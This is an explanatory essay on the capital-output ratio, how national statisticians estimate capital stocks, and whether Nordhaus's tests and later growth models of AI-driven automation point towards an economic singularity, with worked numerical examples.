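# Is the capital stock falling relative to output, and what would that say about an economic singularity?

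## The capital-output ratio and the idea of an economic singularity

The capital-output ratio is the value of the produced assets in use in an economy (buildings, machines, computers, software and, in recent accounts, research and development) divided by the economy's yearly output. An economy with $300 billion in assets and a yearly output of $100 billion has a ratio of 3. Economists have used the ratio to test theories of growth since the mid-twentieth century, and in most of those theories it stays roughly constant.

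In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) put the ratio to a new use. He made it one of several tests of whether progress in computing and artificial intelligence was carrying the US economy towards a burst of ever-faster growth. Anyone could run the tests on national statistics, and he meant later researchers to keep them up to date. In an economy approaching such a burst, the capital stock should rise very fast relative to output, but he found that the US ratio was falling slowly. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised the same argument.

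This counts against an approaching singularity only if runaway growth needs a rising capital-output ratio and the ratio in the statistics is the same as the one in the theory, and neither condition is obviously true.

### Singularity and explosive growth

Nordhaus took the term "singularity" from computer scientists, who use it for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and people no longer affect the pace of invention. In his economic version, growth accelerates sharply after a certain point because improvements in information technology spread through the rest of the economy. To put a date on that point, he defined it as the moment when growth crosses 20% a year.

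Writers on AI more often speak of explosive growth. Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines this as growth above 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had used a range of 20 to 30%, roughly ten times the present rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario, based on the forecasts of the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which world growth jumps from about 2% to 15% in 2027 and to 30% from 2028. In another, growth rises linearly to 18% by 2045.

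Output doubles in 23 years at 3% annual growth, in just under four years at 20%, and in a little over two and a half years at 30%. The world economy has never grown at 20% or 30% a year, but its growth has sped up before. In the historical series that Davidson cites, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Output per person in the leading economies, however, has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years.

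The two terms overlap but differ. An economy growing at a constant 30% meets Davidson's definition, but its growth rate is not rising. In Nordhaus's model, the growth rate rises without limit. The difference matters because the best-known formula for the capital-output ratio applies to steady growth.

### How statisticians estimate a capital stock

Output is a flow, which statisticians can measure from a year's sales and incomes. Capital is harder to measure because most of it was last sold years ago, and much of it will never be sold again.

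*Fixed Assets and Consumer Durable Goods in the United States, 1925–99* (Herman, Katz and colleagues, 2003) describes two ways around this. A physical inventory counts the units of each asset and multiplies them by a price. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, used that method only for cars, because registration records show how many of each model year are still on the road. For everything else it used the perpetual inventory method, which adds up past investment and subtracts depreciation. Berlemann and Wesselhöft (2017) note that almost all capital stock estimates worldwide use this method.

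Depreciation here means the loss of value from wear, obsolescence, accidental damage and ageing. For most assets the Bureau assumes that a fixed fraction of the remaining value disappears each year, so the calculation comes down to one line:

stock at end of year = stock at start of year + investment − depreciation

A hypothetical economy starts with capital of 300 and output of 100. Its output grows 3% a year, it invests 24% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

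| Year | Output | Stock at start | Investment | Depreciation | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 300.00 | 24.00 | 15.00 | 309.00 |
| 2 | 103.00 | 309.00 | 24.72 | 15.45 | 318.27 |
| 3 | 106.09 | 318.27 | 25.46 | 15.91 | 327.82 |

The stock grows every year, yet the ratio of the opening stock to output is 3 in all three.

In practice, statisticians repeat this calculation for each type of asset and then combine the results. In a worked example from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating Methods*, asset A loses 10% of its value a year and asset B loses 20%. Over two years of investment, A grows from 100 to 119 while B shrinks from 50 to 45, so the total rises from 150 to 164. The depreciation rate of the whole stock therefore depends on its mix of assets, and a shift towards short-lived assets such as computers raises the average rate even if no single asset wears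 out faster than before.

The method needs assumptions that investment surveys don't provide. *Perpetual inventory method*, Dey-Chowdhury's article on British practice, lists them as how long each asset lasts on average, how retirements spread around that average, and how value declines with age. The American depreciation rates come from studies of resale prices for used equipment and buildings. Those prices are decent evidence for lorries and warehouses, but the rates are more prone to error for assets too new to have a long resale history.

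### Three versions of the ratio

Once prices change, "capital divided by output" can mean several things.

The current-cost ratio values both the capital stock and output at today's prices. The value of the capital stock is roughly what it would cost to replace it now, allowing for its age and condition.

The real ratio compares quantities. Statisticians divide the value of capital by a price index for capital goods, and the value of output by a price index for output. In the simplest case, if the index is 100 in the base year and 112 now, spending of 14 dollars becomes 12.50 in base-year dollars. The indexes also adjust for quality. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, the index for computers falls by about half, and the same spending counts as about twice as much capital.

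Since value is price times quantity, a simple identity connects the two:

real ratio = current-cost ratio ÷ relative price of capital goods

where the relative price is the price index for capital divided by the price index for output. Suppose both ratios start at 3.0, with the relative price set to 1. Ten years later capital goods have become 20% cheaper relative to everything else, and the current-cost ratio has slipped to 2.7. The real ratio is then 2.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.4. An observer of the first number would report a 10% fall in capital relative to output, an observer of the second a rise of more than 12%, and both would be right. Dearer capital goods reverse the result. If the relative price rises by 20% and the current-cost ratio goes up to 3.3, the real ratio drops to 2.75.

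Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, prefer the current-cost ratio. It has no units, doesn't depend on the choice of base year, and uses the prices people face when they decide what to buy. Real ratios are harder to interpret. In the example of cheaper capital goods, the real ratio rises from 2.4 to 2.7 if the final year is the base, and from 3.0 to 3.4 with the other base. The percentage rise is the same, but the level means nothing by itself. With modern chained indexes, which update their price weights every year, the real values of the parts also no longer add up to the real value of the whole. Nordhaus's test still needs the real ratio, because his argument is about capital that keeps getting better, and current-cost figures can hide that improvement.

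The effective-capital ratio, which exists only in growth models, is the capital stock multiplied by its productivity (how much work each unit of capital does) and divided by output. If price indexes fully adjusted for improvements in quality, measured real capital would already include this multiplier. When the adjustment is incomplete, effective capital grows faster than the statistics show. For example, if better software doubled the work done by each measured unit of capital and no index reflected it, the effective-capital ratio would double for a given output while the real ratio stayed the same. No agency publishes an effective-capital ratio, so anyone testing a theory about it has to use the real ratio instead.

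### Kaldor's observation

The expectation of a constant capital-output ratio goes back to the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor. In 1961 he listed six "stylized facts" that a theory of growth should explain. The fourth was "steady capital-to-output ratios over long periods", with no clear trend up or down after allowing for idle capacity. This means that capital and output tend to grow at the same rate.

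Kaldor's evidence was thin. Herrendorf and colleagues point out that his paper contains no systematic data, only patterns he had distilled from other people's work. Kaldor acknowledged this, and thought a theorist should be free to start from broad tendencies without vouching for their historical accuracy. Robert Solow, whose growth model became the textbook one, accepted that Kaldor's facts were stylized but questioned whether they were facts. *The Great Ratios in economics* (Smith, 2019) reports that in the same year as Kaldor's paper, the economists Klein and Kosobud fitted trend lines to several such ratios in US data for 1900 to 1953. They found significant trends in most of them, including the capital-output ratio. Their test had weaknesses, since the period contained two world wars and simple trend tests can give misleading results for series that drift.

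Later data fit Kaldor's claim of a roughly constant capital-output ratio fairly well, at least when the ratio is measured at current cost. Herrendorf and colleagues find that the ratio in the postwar United States has moved around 2.9 with no clear trend. In Britain it has risen, mainly because house prices rose so much.

Workers can keep getting more equipment while the capital-output ratio holds steady or even falls. Economists call growth in capital per worker capital deepening, and Kaldor listed it as a separate fact. Between 1947 and 2017, by the same authors' figures, real capital per American worker grew 1.4% a year and real output per worker grew 1.8%, so the real ratio fell by about 0.4% a year even as capital deepened.

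### The steady-state formula

Why would the ratio settle anywhere? Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, give the textbook derivation, which starts from the same line of accounting as the perpetual inventory method. Write K for capital, Y for output, s for the investment share, δ for the depreciation rate and g for the growth rate of output. Each year investment adds sY to the stock and depreciation removes δK, so capital grows at the rate

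sY/K − δ

The ratio stays constant when capital grows exactly as fast as output. Setting this expression equal to g and rearranging gives

K/Y = s / (g + δ)

With investment at 24% of output, growth at 3% and depreciation at 5%, the ratio is 0.24 ÷ (0.03 + 0.05), or 3, which is why the economy in the table stayed at 3.

An economy away from this level moves slowly towards it. If depreciation rose from 5% to 6% and nothing else changed, the steady-state ratio would drop from 3 to 2.67. After ten years the actual ratio would have fallen to about 2.80, a decline of 0.7% a year. A change this small can therefore cause a gentle decline lasting a decade or two.

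Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* uses a simpler formula, s/g, which has no depreciation term because Piketty measures saving and income after subtracting depreciation. In the table's first year, net saving is 9 and net income is 85, so the net saving rate is 10.6%. Dividing that by 3% growth gives a ratio of 3.53, the same as dividing the capital stock of 300 by 85. The two formulas describe the same stock but differ in which saving rate stays fixed when growth changes. If growth falls to zero and the gross investment share stays at 24%, the textbook ratio rises to 4.8 and stops there. If the net saving rate stays at 10.6% instead, Piketty's ratio rises without limit. Krusell and Smith object that a constant net saving rate would then require people to save all of their gross income.

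The textbook derivation has only one kind of good, so the current-cost and real ratios are the same. They diverge when capital goods become cheaper relative to other goods. If that relative price falls 1% a year, the existing stock loses value at that rate on top of depreciation, and the current-cost ratio settles at about 0.24 ÷ 0.09, or 2.67. The real ratio rises by about 1% a year for as long as the relative price keeps falling. Kaldor's constant capital-output ratio is therefore compatible with a real ratio that rises permanently.

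The formula is a problem for the singularity argument because growth, g, is in the denominator. If growth rises to 30% a year while investment stays at 24% and depreciation at 5%, the steady-state ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.7. It would be even lower under Piketty's assumption of a constant net saving rate. Faster growth alone reduces the capital stock relative to output, because output grows so quickly that past investment is small by comparison. A prediction that the ratio will soar therefore has to assume either a change in something the formula holds fixed, such as the investment share or the relative price of capital, or growth that never becomes steady.

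## Nordhaus's model and why it predicts a rising ratio

In the steady-state formula, faster growth lowers the capital-output ratio. Nordhaus predicts the opposite because he means the ratio of effective capital to output, and in his model capital becomes more productive every year.

### The model

The economy has one product, which people either consume or turn into new capital, and two inputs. One is information capital (computers, software and related equipment). The other is labour, which grows slowly or not at all and stands in for everything else. Output depends on labour L and on effective capital AK, where A is the productivity of capital:

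Y = F(AK, L)

change in K = sY − δK

The saving rate s and the depreciation rate δ are constant, and A grows at a constant rate h. Nothing raises the productivity of labour directly. The growth rate of output is then a weighted average:

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In competitive markets it equals the capital share, the fraction of income paid to owners of capital.

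Effective capital keeps growing faster than labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how that affects capital's share, α. If σ is below one, capital is a poor substitute for labour. Capital's share shrinks towards zero and growth falls to the growth rate of labour, so better computers eventually stop adding to growth. If σ is exactly one (the Cobb-Douglas case), the share stays constant and so, in the long run, does growth. With a capital share of 0.3, A growing 10% a year and a fixed workforce, output growth settles at (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 10%, or 4.3% a year.

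If σ is above one, capital's share rises towards 100% and output becomes proportional to effective capital. Growth is then

h + sY/K − δ

Since every unit of capital produces more each year, Y/K rises at the rate h. A constant saving rate therefore makes the capital stock grow ever faster, with no upper limit on the growth rate. When h is 10%, the middle term doubles about every seven years.

Output in Nordhaus's model never becomes infinite on a particular date, however. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus does not distinguish a singularity reached at a definite time from one only approached as time goes on. His equations give the second kind, and they depend on A continuing to rise. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), accumulating capital can sustain growth without technical progress, but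 this may require an elasticity well above one. In Nordhaus's model, any elasticity above one is eventually enough because A keeps rising.

### The simulation

Nordhaus found the result surprising, so he checked it numerically. He held labour constant, let capital's productivity grow 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages were growing 200% a year. Workers' share of income was shrinking towards zero, but total income was growing so fast that their pay still rose rapidly. In a revised draft dated January 2017, Nordhaus added that slower growth in effective capital would greatly delay the acceleration.

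The paper gives no saving or depreciation rate for this run. Borrowing them from the hypothetical economy of the previous section (24% of output invested, 5% depreciation, a starting capital-output ratio of 3), with a starting capital share of 30%, produces a similar path:

| Year | Output growth, % a year | Capital share | Effective-capital ratio (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 30% | 1 |
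| 20 | 6.4 | 43% | 6 |
| 40 | 11 | 59% | 31 |
| 60 | 24 | 79% | 130 |
| 70 | 39 | 89% | 220 |

Growth rises along this path without a sudden break. It is visibly higher after 20 years and takes more than 50 years to pass 20% a year, Nordhaus's marker for the singularity.

### How far the ratio rises

The last column follows from the shape of the production function. With a constant elasticity of substitution and units chosen so that everything starts at 1,

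Y = [0.3 (AK)^ρ + 0.7 L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

An elasticity of 1.25 makes ρ equal to 0.2, and capital's share of income works out as

capital share = 0.3 × (AK/Y)^0.2

The term in brackets is the effective-capital ratio. Its exponent is so small that the ratio has to rise a great deal to move the share much. For the capital share to reach 50%, the ratio must be 13 times its starting value. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth crosses 20% a year when the share reaches 80%, which requires a ratio of (0.8 ÷ 0.3)^5, or about 135 times its starting value. The share can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed (1 ÷ 0.3)^5, or about 412 times its starting value, and it stops rising while growth is still accelerating.

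These multiples are very sensitive to the elasticity, so we can't say how large a rise to expect without knowing it. If the elasticity were 2, the ratio would have to rise only sevenfold for an 80% share, and could rise at most 11-fold. If it were 1.1, the ratio would have to rise about 48,000-fold, and could rise at most about 560,000-fold.

A rising effective-capital ratio isn't unique to the singularity case either. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the ordinary ratio K/Y levels off while A keeps growing, so AK/Y rises by 10% a year forever. The same happens in the long run when the elasticity is below one and growth dies out. The rise stops only when the elasticity is above one. So if the effective-capital ratio were flat or falling, the most likely explanation would be that capital's productivity was not growing at anywhere near 10% a year, and the ratio would be weak evidence about whether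 capital can replace labour.

Nordhaus described the model's prediction as a capital stock "in efficiency units" that rises faster and faster relative to output. In the version tabulated above, the ratio rises about 9% a year at first and then somewhat more slowly. Both versions predict a rising ratio, but the real ratio he used as a stand-in fell slowly in his data. Capital counted without the multiplier A can fall relative to output even in his own model.

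### The tests and how they changed

The 2015 paper had seven tests, one on the demand side of the economy and six on the supply side. The revised draft had six, all on the supply side.

| Test | 2015 paper | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers shift spending towards fast-improving goods | Negative | Discussed, no longer counted |
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Not a separate test | Ambiguous |
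| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Negative |
| Capital share rises | Positive, about 100 years away | Positive, about 100 years away |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Negative | Dropped |
| Capital-output ratio rises rapidly | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, over 100 years away | Positive, over 100 years away |
| Wage growth rises | Negative | Dropped |
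| Productivity accelerates outside the IT industries | Discussed, not a separate test | Negative |

The demand-side test was dropped for a theoretical reason. If consumers move their spending towards goods whose production improves 10% a year, consumption growth can approach 10% but can't keep accelerating. In any case, Nordhaus found that Americans had tended to spend slightly less of their budgets on the goods whose prices fell fastest.

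Nordhaus published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. Its six tests, as listed in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, match those of the revised draft. In the article's opening pages, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus calls the conclusion "tentative" and presents the tests as a source of early warnings. The capital data may be several years older than the article, since the capital-stock workbook in its archive, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), has a last-modified date of June 2014.

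Most of the tests that came out against a singularity did so clearly. US growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour don't explain, peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14. Real pay per hour grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–13. The price of capital goods relative to wages fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s but only 0.5% a year in 2000–12.

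For the two tests that came out positive, Nordhaus extended recent trends in a straight line and concluded that a singularity was still a long way off. Capital's share of income had risen about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so he estimated that it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. In the model, however, the share doesn't rise in a straight line. In the version tabulated above, it goes from 40% to 80% in about 45 years, roughly half as long as he projected, so the capital-share test is less reassuring than his date suggests. But output in that version is already growing almost 6% a year when capital's share reaches 40%. The US share was about 40% when he wrote, and US growth was far below 6%. The share may therefore have been rising for reasons outside the model, and Nordhaus suspected that housing and measurement problems accounted for part of the rise.

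From 1990 to 2012, two types of information capital moved in opposite directions as shares of private fixed assets. Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 4.6% to 6.4%, while information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7%.

The last test in the table addresses the common objection that official statistics miss the gains from digital technology. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians were undercounting improvements in business computers, industries that use them, such as airlines, would show rapid productivity growth that recorded inputs couldn't explain. Between 1987 and 2014, only the industry that makes computers and electronics had unusually rapid productivity growth, at nearly 8% a year.

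This leaves technology that households buy, which he put at about 2.5% of GDP. He wrote that even if statisticians understated its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, total productivity growth would be only 0.025 points too low. The correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5% of 10). That is noticeable when total productivity growth is about 1%, but far too little to hide an approaching singularity.

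The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a monthly tracker that uses three of the tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It leaves out the capital-output ratio on the grounds that, in theory, the ratio could move either way. In mid-2026 the Lab rated the rising capital share as strong evidence of a take-off and productivity growth as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence of takeoff" overall.

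### Is the elasticity above one?

The model's distinctive results all depend on an elasticity above one, and economists have argued over its value for more than 60 years. The studies Nordhaus surveyed include estimates on both sides of one. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, who introduced this type of production function in 1961, generally found values below one. Ernst Berndt's estimates in 1976 clustered around 1.2. In a 2008 survey, Robert Chirinko concluded that the weight of the evidence favored a value below one. In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.7 for US manufacturing.

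Nordhaus also estimated the elasticity himself for US business outside farming. If capital replaces labour easily, capital's share of income should rise as capital becomes more plentiful relative to labour, so he inferred the elasticity from the strength of that relationship.

| Period | No time trend | With a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

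He concluded that the elasticity is close to one and that the data can't reliably show whether it is above or below. The difference between the columns deserves more attention than he gave it. The left-hand estimates leave out the trend, which assumes that technical progress favours neither capital nor labour over time. The singularity model instead assumes that all progress goes to capital year after year. The right-hand estimates allow for such a bias, and all of them are below one. The left-hand estimates would suit the model only if price indexes already counted every improvement in capital as a larger quantity of it.

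His figures for information capital alone look more favourable to a singularity. They imply an elasticity of about 1.6 for information-processing equipment over 1929–2015, although only 0.7 for 2000–15. But he derived them from how each asset's share of the capital stock changed as its relative price fell. They measure how readily computers replace other kinds of capital, whereas a singularity in his model depends on how readily computers replace workers.

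A more recent approach starts from what different elasticities would imply about productivity. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, uses US industry accounts for 1987–2021. Over that period capital per unit of labour grew 1.7% a year, while wages rose only 0.9% a year relative to the cost of using capital. Firms were therefore replacing labour with capital much faster than the change in relative costs alone would seem to justify. Either substitution is very easy, or the productivity of the two inputs was changing in a way that encouraged it. Young's equation for the growth of capital's productivity is

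growth of A = TFP growth + labour share × [growth of K/L − σ × growth of W/R] ÷ (σ − 1)

TFP is total factor productivity, and W/R is the wage divided by the rental cost of capital. A matching equation gives the growth of labour's productivity. For capital's and labour's productivity both to have grown, the elasticity must exceed 1.38 over the whole period and 1.72 after 2004.

Almost no direct estimates are that high. Young cites a review by Gechert and colleagues of 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Three quarters of the estimates are below one, and after correcting for journals' tendency to favour certain results, the reviewers arrive at about 0.5. A separate review of US studies by Knoblach and colleagues gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87, and Young's own estimate is about one half. All these estimates depend on strong assumptions, because data on inputs and their prices can't by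 themselves identify both the elasticity and the direction of technical progress. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also questions whether the elasticity is stable, because "capital" covers such different things.

We can also use Young's averages to check Nordhaus's other main assumption, the rapid growth of A. With an elasticity of 0.5, they imply that the productivity of US capital fell by about 0.9% a year. With Nordhaus's elasticity of 1.25, they imply that it rose by about 1.9% a year and that labour's productivity fell slightly. Both figures are far below the 10% a year that Nordhaus assumed, but he meant that rate for information capital, which was still a small part of the total. The figures also exclude any improvement that price indexes already count as more capital. Even so, the US economy of 1987–2021 does not look like the early years of his simulation.

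Young argues that capital productivity can fall even as machines improve, because automation gives capital more tasks to do. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, spreading the same capital over more of them makes each unit of capital look less productive, even though the economy as a whole gains.

### Whether past trends can reveal a threshold

A commenter in an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper objected that he looked for the singularity in the wrong place. The commenter argued that if the decisive event is machines becoming able to improve their own intelligence, growth would take off only after that, so earlier economic data would show no sign of it.

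The objection is sound, but it concerns a different theory from Nordhaus's. In his model, nothing special happens when computers match human intelligence, and growth rises slowly for decades before it explodes. Signs of that process should have been visible, and mostly they weren't. His tests are therefore evidence against a gradual singularity but only weak evidence against an abrupt one. Likewise, his assurance that the displacement of labour "will flash warning signals" long in advance holds only if the approach is gradual.

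Newer models make the threshold idea more precise by letting the scope of automation change. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour can complement each other at any given moment, so a statistician might measure an elasticity below one. But as data and capital accumulate, machines take over more tasks, until capital dominates production and output becomes infinite in finite time. In a model like this, today's elasticity is a poor guide to what happens once machines can do most jobs, because it describes an economy in which they can't. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically and break the regularities Kaldor described.

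A hidden threshold is hard to rule out because almost any record of slow growth is compatible with it. A contributor to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* argued that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist. He therefore took the recent stagnation as a reason to expect a singularity at least 20 to 40 years later than one otherwise would, while still leaving a meaningful chance of an early one.

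In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson concluded instead that Nordhaus's model had failed. By his count, the data contradicted four of its six predictions, and the best estimates of the elasticity were also below one. He accepted that other models of a singularity were possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete one that fitted the data better.

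Jones and Tonetti have since built a model that comes closer to the historical record but does not produce anything like Nordhaus's explosion. They calibrate it on past automation and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks well below one. Growth still accelerates, because rapidly improving machines take over more tasks from slowly improving people. But it accelerates very slowly, because the tasks that still need people limit output even after machines do most of the work.

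## Growth models in which the ratio stays flat or falls

Fast growth makes a high ratio of capital to output hard to sustain. Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output and its output grows 30% a year. To keep the ratio at 3, capital must also grow 30% a year, which takes new capital worth 90% of annual output. If 5% of capital wears out each year, replacing it takes another 15% of output. The total is 105% of output, so the ratio would fall even if people consumed nothing.

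The steady-state formula, s/(g + δ), gives the level where the ratio would settle instead. The table assumes 5% depreciation and a single kind of good, so the current-cost and real ratios are the same.

| Output growth, % a year | Ratio with 24% of output going to investment | Ratio with 50% going to investment | Investment share that would hold the ratio at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 24% |
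| 10 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 2.0 | 75% |
| 30 | 0.69 | 1.4 | 105% |

At 30% growth, even an economy that invested all its output couldn't keep the ratio above 1 ÷ 0.35, or 2.9. The ratio would also fall quickly, covering half the distance to a new steady state in just over two years, compared with almost nine at 3% growth. If growth jumped from 3% to 30% while investment stayed at 24% of output, the ratio would drop from 3 to 2.4 after one year, 1.2 after five and 0.8 after ten.

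The formula takes the growth rate as given. A growth model also has to explain how so much output could come from so little capital. Each unit of capital could become more productive, capital could take over people's work, or both could happen.

### Two ratios in Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus combines them. Late in his singularity case, when nearly all income goes to capital, output is a constant multiple of effective capital: Y = cAK. This determines both ratios:

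effective-capital ratio = AK/Y = 1/c

ordinary ratio = K/Y = 1/(cA)

The first is the ceiling that the effective-capital ratio approaches. The second falls 10% a year towards zero, because A grows 10% a year.

The version of his simulation tabulated in the previous section also gives the ordinary ratio:

| Year | Ordinary ratio | Effective-capital ratio (start = 1) | Yearly return on capital after depreciation |
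|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 6 | 13% |
| 40 | 1.7 | 31 | 30% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 130 | 78% |
| 70 | 0.6 | 220 | about 140% |

The ordinary ratio falls from the first year, by about 1% a year at the start and almost 4% a year by year 60.

The ratio also falls in any model with one kind of good and a growth rate that rises without limit. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ, and the investment share s can't exceed one. Capital growth can therefore rise without limit only if Y/K does too, so K/Y falls towards zero. If only output growth rises without limit, K/Y still falls.

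Nordhaus's test can still be right because he applied it to the real ratio, which rises or falls depending on how much of the improvement in capital the price indexes record. In the run above, the real ratio would rise at the start even if the indexes recorded only a tenth of the improvement. For it to rise in year 60, they would have to record more than a third, and very late in the singularity, nearly all of it.

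A slowly falling real ratio is therefore decent evidence that an economy is not in the early years of his simulation. For mismeasurement to explain the fall, price indexes would have to miss about 90% of a 10% yearly improvement. The same fall would be weak evidence about an economy far into explosive growth, but the test would be unnecessary by then.

### When capital goods keep getting cheaper

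In Nordhaus's model old machines improve along with new ones. In national accounts, technical progress more often appears as cheaper new capital goods, which reduce the value of the old ones. Suppose output grows 30% a year while capital goods become 20% a year cheaper relative to output (with all rates compounded continuously). Falling prices again act like extra depreciation, so the current-cost ratio settles at

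0.24 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 0.44

The real ratio rises about 20% a year. After ten years it is more than seven times as high, while the current-cost ratio hasn't changed.

In this steady state, the trend in the real ratio depends only on the price of capital goods, so the ratio would rise just as fast if output grew 3% a year. A rising real ratio therefore indicates that capital is getting cheaper, and we can't tell from it alone whether growth is explosive or ordinary.

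The real ratio also would not rise straight away. If both ratios started at 3 and growth jumped to 30% overnight, the real ratio would drop to 1.6 in about four years and would need more than nine years to get back to 3. Growth is unlikely to jump overnight, but a gradual acceleration also lowers the ratio for a while.

Trammell and Korinek discuss a model, which they credit to Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, in which capital goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Machines build machines without human help, but consumer goods still need workers. Suppose capital receives a third of the income from making consumer goods. If the capital stock grows 30% a year, consumption grows a third as fast, at 10%. Real capital then rises about 20% a year relative to consumption, but the relative price of capital goods falls at the same rate, so the value of capital relative to consumption stays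 constant.

This is the closest case in Trammell and Korinek's survey to fast growth with a rising real ratio, and workers keep a constant share of the income from consumer goods. They set it aside because the result depends on an elasticity of exactly one in the consumer-goods sector. If the elasticity is lower, labour holds back consumption, and if it is higher, labour's share falls towards zero.

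### Output proportional to capital

The simplest model of growth driven by capital leaves labour out altogether and makes output a fixed multiple of the capital stock. Economists call it the AK model, after the equation Y = AK. Since A already stands for something that grows in Nordhaus's model, q can stand for the fixed multiple here:

Y = qK

growth = sq − δ

K/Y = 1/q

In the textbook model, each extra machine has fewer workers to operate it and adds less output than the last, so a higher investment share raises the capital-output ratio but not long-run growth. In the AK model, returns to capital don't diminish, so a higher investment share raises growth permanently and leaves the ratio unchanged. The steady-state formula s/(g + δ) still holds, but technology fixes the ratio at 1/q, and growth adjusts so that g + δ = sq.

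If the ratio of capital to output is 3, then q, the output per dollar of capital, is one third. With 24% of output invested and 5% depreciation, the economy grows 3% a year, the same as the hypothetical economy with workers. In this model, full automation would not be enough for explosive growth if the automated capital stock produced no more output per dollar than today's economy does. Even investing all output would raise growth to only 28% a year. With 24% of output invested, 30% growth requires a q of 1.46, which again means a ratio of about 0.7.

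Trammell and Korinek interpret the multiple, q, as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. In their basic case, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so output is the sum of what each produces. While q is fixed, the ratio of capital to output rises for a time, because workers' share of output shrinks. If q is 0.5 and workers start out producing half of all output, the ratio starts at 1 and climbs towards 2. If q rises because machines get better at building machines, growth keeps accelerating, and once workers' share is small, the ratio falls as fast as q rises.

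They also show how an economy could reach full automation without any earlier change in the capital-output ratio. Suppose robots that can do any job exist but cost too much. In ordinary growth, capital per worker and wages rise together, even if the ratio stays constant, so a robot eventually becomes worth its price. If capital's share of income is one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that replaces one worker.

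Growth accelerates less when natural resources are scarce. In one example, land and other resources receive 5% of income, and automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. If general productivity grows 1% a year, steady growth rises from about 1.5% to 20% a year. With the investment and depreciation rates used above, the ratio of capital to output falls from 3.7 to just under 1.

### What happens if people save more

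So far the investment share has stayed fixed, but people might invest much more if capital became much more productive. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let households choose. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of difficulty, and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Once few enough tasks need people, capital and labour become interchangeable at the margin and the economy behaves like an AK model. Long-run growth is then

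growth = (q − ρ − δ) ÷ η

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. They set q at 0.5, ρ at 4%, δ at 10% and η at 2, which gives growth of 18% a year.

The ratio of capital to output is about 2.15 at the model's initial values and only slightly lower in the long run, at 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. Growth is roughly nine times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario, but households invest 56% of output instead of about a quarter. The extra investment almost exactly offsets the effect of faster growth on the ratio.

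Between those points the ratio can move in both directions. If machines became able to do every task overnight, the initial capital stock and workforce would produce 31% more output, and the ratio would drop from 2.15 to 1.64. It would then climb back towards 2 as capital accumulated, so someone who saw only this second phase would see fast growth with a rising ratio.

Korinek and Suh also consider an economy that depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Automation eventually leads to stagnation there, because extra capital earns less and less until people stop adding to it. If the resource receives 10% of income and their other values are unchanged, the stagnant economy's ratio would end up near 6.4, about three times where it started and the highest in their scenarios.

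*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses the same 18% growth rate to show that a given growth rate doesn't determine the ratio. An economy that invested only 25% of its output and lost 5% of its capital a year could grow at 18% if q were 0.92. Its ratio would be about 1.1, roughly half that of Korinek and Suh's economy. Latham-Proença doesn't choose between the two, because he knows of no credible estimate of q for a capital stock made up of robots, data centres, factories, mines and the machinery to reproduce them.

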